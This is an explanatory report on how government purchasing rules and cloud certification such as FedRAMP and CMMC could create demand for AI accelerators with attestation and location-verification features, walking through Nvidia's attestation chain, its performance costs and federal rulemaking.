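# Government procurement and cloud certification as a source of demand for governed AI accelerators

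## What governed accelerators are and why governments might buy them

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. A governed accelerator has hardware features that let someone other than its user verify or limit certain things about it, such as which chip it is, what software it runs, roughly where it is, and whether it has a current licence. Policy researchers have proposed such chips mainly to prevent smuggling and to check compliance with future agreements on AI, and most of the debate is about whether a law should compel chipmakers to build them. But governments also buy and rent computing themselves and decide which cloud firms may sell to their agencies, so they could require governed chips for their own AI. It is unclear whether the rest of the market would follow.

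A US agency that wants to run a language model over confidential case files on GPUs rented from a cloud firm can check, before it signs, whether the firm holds an authorisation under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. If the firm offers Nvidia's H100, the agency can also look up that chip's certificate under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the federal standard for encryption modules. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the testing, gives the certificate's number as 5446 and its security level as 2. Nvidia also markets software to such customers, and its *Government-Ready AI Enterprise Software* advertises FIPS 140-3 encryption and adherence to FedRAMP's "High" controls.

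All of this concerns a company or a type of product, so the agency learns nothing from it about the particular boards that will process its files. The agency relies on the cloud firm's word, and on whatever an auditor saw on the last visit, for assurance that the boards are H100s, run the approved firmware, and stand in the building named in the contract, and that no technician can read their memory.

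Attestation would replace some of that trust with a check. The device signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, using a key held in its hardware. Attestation normally comes with confidential computing, in which a workload runs in an isolated, encrypted area that the machine's operator cannot read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points to existing attestation features on GPUs and ordinary processors, though as of April 2025 the GPU version did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, which is how large models usually run. The agency might therefore get an attestation if it asked, but a certificate for the chip does not oblige the cloud firm to supply one.

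### Chips that report and chips that stop

Location verification, another feature often raised in this debate, means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to a trusted server. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes servers in key regions that periodically "ping" each chip. The delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server, which is enough to show, for instance, that a chip is not in China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on the subject, puts the precision at about 50 miles and argues that a software update would be enough to add the feature.

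The other is the operating licence, a renewable digital permission that a chip needs to run at all or to run without limits. An earlier report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposes a security module on the chip that ties its operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The later working paper describes an offline variant in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or switches off when the licence runs out.

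Attestation and location verification share engineering with licensing, but they produce information that a person must decide how to act on, whereas a licence acts on the chip directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that enforcement built into the hardware is among the least mature. Petrie and colleagues make the same distinction on political grounds, arguing that chips that only verify would give states no new coercive power.

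Reporting and enforcement are harder to separate than they look, though. In the design that Petrie and colleagues propose, an auxiliary "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and its firmware can either answer questions about the chip or enforce rules on it. They also suggest that the processor could block the chip unless its owner installs regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A buyer who accepts the reporting version therefore needs to know who can change the firmware.

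American legislation has so far been limited to reporting. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its text, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is not to be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, wants to go further. Reuters described an earlier two-part plan of his to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. He may revive the second part. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí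 puede rastrear sus* (2026), he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

A government buying chips for itself has different interests from one policing exports. An agency has an obvious use for attestation, since its own files are at stake, and some use for proof of location if it cares which country holds them. Operating licences are less attractive, because a benefits system running on chips whose licences someone else renews would have a new way to fail. Government purchasing therefore seems likely to favour reporting features over operating licences.

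### Why chipmakers hold back

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that chipmakers are unlikely to develop verification on their own, and even less likely to do so in time for the data centres now being built. It says that no single firm has the necessary mix of skills, resources and incentives, and that private companies tend to undersupply public goods such as safety and cybersecurity. IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how worn a car was but buyers did not, so buyers held back until sellers could prove the mileage.

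The comparison with odometers is a good one, but it also weakens the public-good argument, because car buyers wanted to know the mileage and a carmaker could expect them to value the instrument. IFP lists many parties that want verification, including AI developers with claims to prove, data-centre operators, and customers who want to be sure they are getting the model they pay for. The market has already responded to some demand from customers, since Petrie and colleagues credit confidential computing to demand for better protection of models and data. The public-good argument is much stronger for features that benefit outsiders, since few customers would pay extra so that a regulator can find their chips.

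Nvidia's conduct fits this reading fairly well. In December 2025 it announced its fleet-management software, Fleet Intelligence, under a headline that included the words "Opt-In". Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but that the company did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a legislator, gives a different account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalls Nvidia's representatives responding to the same requirements in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for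 comment, so the claim rests on his memory.

With legislation close, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia had built the tool unprompted and offered it as an option, and by the company's count it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China.

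Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to leave such features out. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Chip Security Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs. The bigger worry is that customers will distrust the chip. In August 2025, Nvidia declared that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials had warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors". A chip without the feature is the better product for a buyer who fears Washington more than their cloud provider, even if it is somewhat slower.

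Proponents have an answer, at least in principle. In its working paper, CNAS distinguishes well-designed mechanisms from the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials, and argues that verification needs no secret monitoring. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that suspicious buyers can inspect it. It also matters whether buyers can switch to a rival chip without the mechanisms. CNAS argued in January 2024 that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to agree to put the mechanisms in every leading chip. This works only as long as the supply chain stays concentrated.

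### Two proposals and their scope

Petrie and colleagues put forward the purchasing idea in a short list of policies that would "create a demand for the technology". One item belongs to export control, and it is there that location verification appears. The other two concern governments as customers:

- Data-centre security standards "such as FedRAMP" could include requirements for tamper protection and attestation.
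- Chips that governments procure for high-security applications could have to meet the same requirements, "if they would not significantly hamper that procurement".

The wording is narrower than a summary of the idea suggests. Neither item mentions operating licences or location checks, and the second leaves out ordinary agency purchases. The proviso about hampering procurement applies only to the second item, not to FedRAMP, but it is broad enough that an agency short of computing power, or able to find only one compliant supplier, could invoke it immediately. Petrie and colleagues also identify a bottleneck that affects both items. No applicable standard exists for some of the relevant components, such as tamper protection suited to AI chips, so purchasing officers cannot require conformity with one.

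The January 2024 CNAS report proposed a different reward, access to foreign markets. In an ordinary advance market commitment, a government signs a binding contract that guarantees a market for a product not yet developed, as governments have done for vaccines. Under CNAS's "advance export market commitments", the Commerce Department would promise chip firms such access if they built specified security features into controlled products. It could promise not to extend controls to new countries, to ease licensing for lower-risk customers in China, or to replace blanket controls with controls on particular uses and users. No public money would change hands. The December 2024 working paper kept the principle but called it conditional export licensing. The department would define a set of features, and new restrictions would not apply to chips that had them.

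CNAS would reward chipmakers with export permissions, while Petrie and colleagues would have governments reward them partly with orders. The value of a permission depends on the sales it allows, and in 2024 those looked large, given what chip firms had lost to export controls. By December 2026 they looked less likely. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and that another measure in the defence package would block sales there of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Chipmakers can't easily rely on a promise of market access from the Commerce Department when Congress may close the same market by statute.

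Export rules also don't cover the agency in the example. The Chip Security Act concerns chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's new requirement concerns neoclouds outside the United States. Neither covers a GPU that an American cloud firm installs in Virginia and rents to an American agency, but purchasing rules could.

### Who has to buy, and what "default" means

Captive demand means purchases that a government can direct by rule, because it is the buyer or because the seller needs its approval. It comes from three groups of buyers. Government agencies buy or rent accelerators for their own work. Public compute programmes provide publicly funded computing to researchers and firms. Certified clouds are private companies that need an authorisation such as FedRAMP to serve agencies. The two purchasing items from Petrie and colleagues cover part of the first group and, through FedRAMP, the third. They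 do not cover public compute programmes, although a ministry that pays for a national AI cluster could write the same condition into its tender.

Certified clouds differ from the other two groups because they also have private customers. When a ministry buys governed chips for its own cluster, the effect may be limited to that cluster. A cloud firm that buys them to keep its authorisation has to decide whether to equip only the part of its business that serves government or all of it. If it equips all of it, private workloads would also run on governed chips, even though no purchasing rule covers them.

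"Default" also needs defining. A default is the state in which every customer receives a product, and a feature can be part of that state in three senses. It can be *fitted*, meaning the hardware is capable of it; *switched on*, meaning it operates unless somebody turns it off; or *relied on*, meaning somebody refuses a service, a licence or a contract when the check fails.

CNAS observed in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions that on-chip governance needs. Fleet Intelligence was at first optional for customers, but Nvidia is now making it compulsory for one group. Relying on such features is less common, though CNAS gives two examples from outside government. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, and many multiplayer games keep cheats out by using the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small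 security component that stores keys and records what a computer loaded at start-up.

A feature can also be installed and switched on but still not be secure enough to rely on. CNAS warned in the same report that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and it estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. It also noted that governments need not use the features as soon as chips carry them. This makes the features easier for a government to ask for, but it also worries buyers who suspect that somebody will switch them on later.

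## How attestation lets a buyer check an accelerator

Attestation is a sequence of checks, each depending on the one before. The steps are much the same for all chipmakers. Nvidia's GPUs serve as the example here because Nvidia publishes its steps in some detail.

### From the factory key to the buyer's decision

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer can never access the key. Because nobody can produce the chip's signature without the private key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip.

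The buyer also needs to know whose key it is. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device, and the buyer's software follows a short chain of certificates back to Nvidia. Nvidia can later withdraw a certificate, and its *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives a certificate's current status.

The next check covers the software. As the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all, and engineers call these hashes measurements. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives an example from BlueField-3, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first piece of firmware that can change,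 and another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The chip measures firmware before running it, so altered firmware starts too late to change its own measurement.

Measurement only records what loaded. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two protections that restrict what can load. Secure boot allows a device to run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and rollback protection blocks versions numbered below a minimum held in secure memory. Rollback protection matters because old firmware is correctly signed but may contain flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed.

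The buyer's software sends the GPU a challenge, which is a random number used only once. The GPU puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs the report. Without the random number, a dishonest operator could record one good report and replay it in later checks.

A verifier checks the signature and the certificates and compares the measurements with approved values. Nvidia publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. It can revoke the manifest for a driver with a known flaw, and that driver then fails the check. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two options for customers, a cloud service that returns a signed result and a verifier that they run themselves. The host processor needs a separate check, and Intel describes using two independent verifiers, Intel's for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU.

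In the last step, the buyer applies its own policy to the result. Usually the buyer keeps its data and model encrypted and releases the decryption keys only to machines that pass. The GPU in a machine that fails still works, and its owner can rent it to somebody else. The buyer can therefore enforce its policy on its own work without anyone having the power to disable the GPU.

Nvidia makes the chip, issues the certificate, publishes the approved values and often runs the verifier. An agency that runs its own verifier depends on Nvidia for everything else. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had worked through the whole sequence still asked, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A match shows that the software is a version Nvidia approved, which protects well against a dishonest technician at the cloud firm. It does little for a buyer who distrusts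 Nvidia. That buyer would want an outside laboratory to have examined the product.

### What current accelerators support

The restriction to single GPUs that Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 no longer applies to Nvidia's newer servers. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed its B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, for single-GPU use only. Nvidia has since added multi-GPU use on the B200, according to the *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software, and extended it to the B300 in version 1.1.0. Up to eight GPUs can now share one protected environment, and the links between them are encrypted. The older H100 and H200 have a mode in which Nvidia attests eight GPUs and the four switches that join them but leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to keep it fast.

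Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain covering a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says the rack is in full production. Attesting a rack is harder than attesting each chip in it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed the open problems for a conference talk in June, including gaps in the standards for attestation policies and the difficulty of binding separate parts into one trusted system so that nobody can substitute a part or relay a report from a machine elsewhere. The gaps in policy standards are a particular nuisance for purchasing officers, because each agency would have to define for itself what counts as a pass.

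AMD appears to be catching up, though this is based on its own claims about a very new product. It launched its MI400 series in July and advertises device-level attestation, encrypted memory and encrypted links for Helios, the rack built around the MI455X (AMD, 2026).

Google has mostly used attestation for its own checks. It extended its hardware security design to its own accelerators, called TPUs, beginning with the sixth generation, Trillium. The extension was for Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' personal data in the cloud. The service's trusted machines run only attested workloads and attest to one another before they exchange data. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) adds that the isolation relies on AMD hardware. For outside customers who want to do the checking themselves, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a TPU 8tx, meant for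 confidential work by regulated companies and governments, which was still "coming soon" in May 2026. Meanwhile, Google Cloud rents out machines with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and one customer says it chose them for their signed attestation of both processor and GPU.

Amazon builds attestation on Nitro, the security hardware in its servers, and the result is a signed document describing the virtual machine a customer started. An agency renting Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, should ask whether that document also covers the accelerator's firmware.

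### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a GPU down, and how much depends largely on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and then off. One of the two slowdowns it measured comes from the encrypted command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds each time the host computer hands the GPU a piece of work. In one test, a language model needed about 185 of these handovers for each step of its output, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software that bundles the handovers removes most of this delay.

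The other slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which cut link bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18%. Better software cannot remove it, but a customer can arrange the work so that the GPUs exchange less data. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it slows down more than tuned inference (running a finished model).

The table compares these results with Nvidia's own figures and those in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Its third column converts each loss of output into an equivalent number of GPUs for a customer that rents 1,000.

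| Hardware and work | Cost of protection | Equivalent loss from 1,000 GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, inference, tuned software | about 3% less output | 30 | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, inference, software as shipped | 34–39% less output | 340–390 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% less output | 100–130 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server, inference | 1.0–7.5% less output | 10–75 | Nvidia |
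| One H100, inference | responses 21–30% slower | no direct equivalent | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |

Nvidia's headline figure, "up to 98%" of normal performance, is therefore near the top of its own results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably would like the slowdown to be small, but they also published the bad results. They did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. If so, a purchasing rule that required only proof of identity and firmware should reduce performance far less than one that also required encrypted processing.

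### Checking machines when they arrive

A government that buys its own servers can start checking them on delivery. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends that the receiving department run an automated test on every machine. To pass, a machine must have secure boot enabled, an active TPM and a valid platform certificate that matches the parts inside. The guide also recommends writing the test into the contract, so that buyers can treat a machine that fails as defective and return it.

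The manufacturer creates the platform certificate when it builds the machine. The certificate ties the machine to a maker, model and serial number and lists its internal components, so the test can expose a counterfeit or swapped part. Resellers often upgrade machines before delivery, and the NSA wants contracts to require them to issue a "delta" certificate that records each hardware change. Purchasing officers have to ask for some of this explicitly, because the TPM in a server is typically an add-on and some makers supply platform certificates only as an option. The guide suggests that organisations that cannot yet test every machine run a pilot on randomly chosen ones, perhaps on an isolated network in case one is compromised.

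The 2023 guide does not deal with accelerators. A platform certificate could list eight GPUs by serial number, but that would only confirm that the right boards are installed, without checking their firmware. One remedy, recommended in the guide's closing pages, is to prefer components that support standard security protocols such as SPDM, which lets a part prove its identity and report its firmware. According to the guide, signed manifests of approved firmware are also expected to become part of the process.

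Nvidia now supplies much of what those pages anticipated. Its GPUs sign their measurements through SPDM, and Nvidia has brought the same method to its network cards and to the switch that connects GPUs in its newest racks. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* lists the approved TPM values for each software release of its systems. An agency could therefore run the NSA's test on the whole server and then send a fresh challenge to each GPU, network card and switch. It would check the certificates against the order and the measurements against the manifests, and return any server with a part that failed. The contract would also have to require a delta certificate whenever a technician replaces a GPU, so that the server's certificates still match its parts.

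When an agency rents accelerators, the cloud firm receives the servers, so the agency would have to require the firm by contract to run the delivery test and share the results. The agency can still do the start-up check itself.

### An agency rents 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an agency rents 1,000 B200s, in 125 servers of eight, to run a language model over its case files. It first writes a policy requiring that every GPU be a B200 with confidential mode on, every certificate be current, and every server run a firmware and driver combination listed in Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

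On the first day, the agency's software starts a protected virtual machine on each server and sends each one a fresh challenge. It receives 125 reports from the host processors and 1,000 from the GPUs, and passes them to the verifiers, which return their results as a list of fields. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes fields for whether a certificate is good, revoked or of unknown status, whether the random numbers match, and whether the verifier could read the approved values.

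The policy needs a rule for certificates whose status is "unknown". A cautious agency would count them as failures, but then an outage at the service that reports certificate status could stop new machines from starting. Operating licences have a more severe form of this weakness, which makes them unattractive to agencies. Storing recent answers for about a day would reduce the risk, but the agency would learn about a revocation slightly late.

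The agency should also count the device certificates, since a thousand GPUs should produce a thousand different ones. If the reports for two GPUs carry the same certificate, the cloud firm may be charging twice for one chip.

Suppose 121 servers pass and four fail. Two of the four run a driver whose approval Nvidia has revoked. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats such a driver as no longer usable, so the cloud firm installs a newer one and the agency repeats the test. The third contains a GPU whose firmware matches no approved value. Because the eight GPUs in a server share one protected environment, the agency refuses the whole server, as the NSA would refuse a defective delivery. The fourth holds eight genuine H200s, an older model, so the dispute there is mainly about the bill. Once the two servers with the newer driver pass their second test, the agency has 984 GPUs at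 work, and the other two servers never receive a key to the case files.

For each machine, the agency keeps the challenge, the original signed reports, the verifier's results, the policy version and the decision. The original reports are worth storing because, if Nvidia revokes a firmware version six months later, the agency can look up which machines ran it and which files they processed.

The result of a start-up check also becomes outdated. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that Nvidia is making compulsory for some cloud firms abroad, repeats its integrity checks daily or on demand and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia offers it free to cloud tenants and owners, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A purchasing rule that relied on the tool would exclude the H100, although the H100 can produce an attestation report by other means.

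### How timing limits where a chip can be

The agency may also want to know that the GPUs are in the country that the contract names, which a trusted server can check by timing each chip's signed reply to a challenge. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip cannot exceed half of what the signal could have covered:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the limit there falls to about 100 km. The larger figure is the safe one unless the verifier knows the whole route runs through ordinary fibre.

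Any delay that the verifier cannot subtract widens the circle in which the chip could be. If the chip takes 2 ms to compute its signature, for example, the radius grows by 300 km. Campaigners claim that location checks can be precise to 50 miles (about 80 km), which requires a total round trip of roughly 0.5 ms at the speed of light, or 0.8 ms in fibre. The trusted server must therefore be fairly close to the chip, and circles from several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

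A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler could not fool the check by placing another computer beside the trusted server, because the reply must be signed with the key inside the chip. The method fails if someone extracts that key. It is weaker if the verifier relies on typical internet delays instead of the physical limit, because an unusually fast line would then make a distant chip look close.

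Companies already use versions of these location checks. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes a tool that locates chips by measuring the delay to Nvidia's servers, without GPS. Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres for security. Timing can support a claim that the GPUs are in the United States, but it cannot show that they are in the building named in the contract, so somebody still has to visit.

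### What a valid report leaves open

A GPU's certificate identifies the GPU but not the customer using it. This hardly matters to an agency checking its own rented machines, but a government that wants to learn who else uses governed chips would need cloud firms to verify their customers separately. Even then, a customer that one firm refuses can split its work among several others.

A valid report also doesn't show what the work is for. The measurements cover firmware, drivers and the software the virtual machine loaded at startup, and a GPU's report can look the same whether the GPU is processing benefit claims or designing malware. Ansari, drawing on earlier research, concludes that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Cloud firms can make a rougher guess from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software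 identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ammann and Dalrymple write in the IFP essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that developers cannot yet make verifiable claims about how they trained a model without giving outsiders full access to it.

Even the narrower claims in a report depend on the hardware's resistance to attack. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current protections, and the cloud firm's staff have that access every day.

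Finally, attestation covers only the machines that take part. Fleet Intelligence collects no data from a server until an operator installs its software there, and good reports from other servers are no evidence about one that the cloud firm left off the list. The agency in the example can accept this limit, since a machine that never passed the check never received a key to the agency's files. A government that wanted to account for every advanced chip in a country would also need sales records and inspections to find the chips that never report.

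## How a federal purchasing rule is made and where it weakens

The agency that rented 1,000 GPUs voluntarily wrote its own attestation policy. Another agency could rent the same servers and check none of them. A purchasing rule would remove that choice by making the check a condition of every contract it covers. Such rules take years to write, and officials can later suspend or waive them, so a governed-accelerator rule could fail at several points for reasons unrelated to the chips.

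### From an act of Congress to a supplier's signature

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchases by most executive agencies, and a supplement, DFARS, adds rules for the Defense Department. Congress rarely writes contract terms itself and instead instructs regulators to write them. The regulators publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final one. *FY 2026 NDAA*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the latest annual defence act, says the process can take two to four years or longer.

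The finished rule usually consists of two pieces of standard text. A solicitation provision lists what bidders must certify or show before they can win. A contract clause binds the winner and often requires it to include the same terms in its subcontracts.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live* (2025) describes the DFARS text that took effect on 10 November 2025. The office running a purchase chooses which of three levels a contractor must meet. Contractors at level 1 assess themselves, those at level 2 either assess themselves or hire a certified outside assessor, and the government assesses those at level 3. The contractor posts the result in a Pentagon database, and one of its officials must affirm every year that the firm still complies. Without a current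 status at the required level, a firm cannot win the contract or have it extended.

A firm that affirms falsely risks prosecution under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly bills it on false pretences. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) predicts that the Justice Department will keep using the act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. These cases depend heavily on what the firm knew when it signed. A signed attestation report from a GPU would help investigators because it is dated evidence of the firmware the GPU was running, whereas an annual affirmation is only the firm's own statement.

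A president can start a federal purchasing rule without Congress. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued a memo to carry out the order in December, and the Pentagon issued contract language in October 2026. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The contract language came about 15 months after the order, which is quick, but Pentagon components may tailor it to each purchase.

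Agencies can also issue a class deviation, which lets their contracting officers use new text before the formal rule exists. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* did this from 1 February 2026 for the part of the FAR on information and supply-chain security, where a rule on governed accelerators would most naturally go. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports that the regulators planned 12 proposed rules to revise the whole FAR by the end of the year. New requirements are easier to add while the text is being revised, but the overhaul's declared purpose is to remove requirements.

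### What Section 1513 asks for

Congress has already ordered one rule that could include attestation. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, tells the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

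The framework must be risk-based, with protection proportional to the harm that would follow if somebody stole or tampered with the AI. The most capable systems come first, and the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its most sensitive military and intelligence computing. The department must draw on existing guidance where it can, including security publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and build the framework as an extension of schemes such as CMMC. It must then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it.

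It is unclear whether any of this covers accelerators. The definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, training methods, data and the software used to evaluate a system, but not chips. However, the list follows the words "all associated components" and begins with "including", so it is probably not exhaustive. The framework must also address adversarial tampering and counterfeit parts, and it seems hard for the department to address counterfeit parts while ignoring hardware. A chipmaker could still argue that Congress would have mentioned chips if it had meant to include them.

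Even on the generous reading, the duty falls on the contractor that hosts the AI, not on the company that made its GPUs. A cloud firm would have to buy accelerators that support attestation, and the rule would affect the chipmaker only through the firm's orders.

The section also gives opponents of strict requirements an argument, because the Secretary must weigh the security benefit of the DFARS text against how much it would slow the development and deployment of AI. A requirement for start-up attestation should pass that test easily, but opponents of a requirement for encrypted training could cite the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured. The statute also calls for requirements that are "narrowly tailored" to each task, so the most likely outcome is an attestation requirement for contractors that host the most capable models and weaker requirements for everyone else.

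Nobody knows when this will happen. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only a 16 June 2026 deadline for a status update to Congress. Neither that update nor any draft DFARS rule appears to be public. The department owes the update to committees, not the public, so it may have been delivered without being published. A companion provision, Section 1512, covers the department's own AI security policy and requires a review. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), gave 31 August as the date for that review.

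### The scheme that was meant to carry it

CMMC is also a poor vehicle at the moment. It began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the first version called for outside assessments across the defence industry. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the department reviewed the program in 2021, then introduced a simpler version that cut five levels to three and relied more on self-assessment, and the program was then largely on hold for three years while the department finished its regulations. Contract requirements did not begin until November 2025.

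The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements ran as planned for eight months. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, due that November, which would have required outside assessments of contractors handling sensitive information. It cited compliance costs, especially for small firms, and gave a task force 60 days to propose reforms. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the department told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next convenient modification. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain.

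A rule can pass through Congress, two sets of regulations and the start of enforcement, and still lose its expensive independent check, the one done by outsiders, through two memos. Attestation has some advantage here because software can do it in seconds without an assessor's visit, though someone would still need to examine the chip's design.

Two features of CMMC would need to change before it could cover accelerators. It assesses the contractor's own information systems, not the products the contractor delivers, and its clauses exclude contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are sold to the government in the same form as to anyone else. A Pentagon purchase of standard GPU servers would probably be exempt for that reason, but a contract to host a model for the Pentagon would not be.

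### How a rule reaches a chip inside a product

Regulators have proposed a purchasing rule about chips that deals directly with the off-the-shelf problem. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 bars agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from others the government may add. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the FAR, published its proposed text in February 2026, more than three years after the act.

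Federal law exempts commercial products from many new purchasing statutes unless the regulators decide in writing that an exemption would harm the government. Section 5949 does not mention commercial products, so the Council said it intended to make that written decision, along with similar ones for off-the-shelf items and small purchases. If Congress passed a statute on governed accelerators that also failed to mention commercial products, the rule would miss nearly every accelerator on the market unless the regulators chose to include them.

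The proposal's basic ban would cover any electronic product or service that includes a banned chip. Its definition of an electronic service includes any service that uses electronic products, and the IT services it covers include commercial cloud computing, so an agency could not avoid the rule by renting a server instead of buying one. For critical systems, mainly military and intelligence ones, the ban would also cover products that use other products containing a banned chip. The Council's example is a ground station that has no banned chip but controls a drone that has one.

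A supplier would comply in these steps:

1. Before bidding, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips in its products come from, using suppliers' websites, a government list, or questions to its own suppliers.
2. It certifies in its bid that the products contain no banned chips, or discloses the ones it found so that the agency can consider a waiver.
3. It puts the clause into its subcontracts for electronic products and services.
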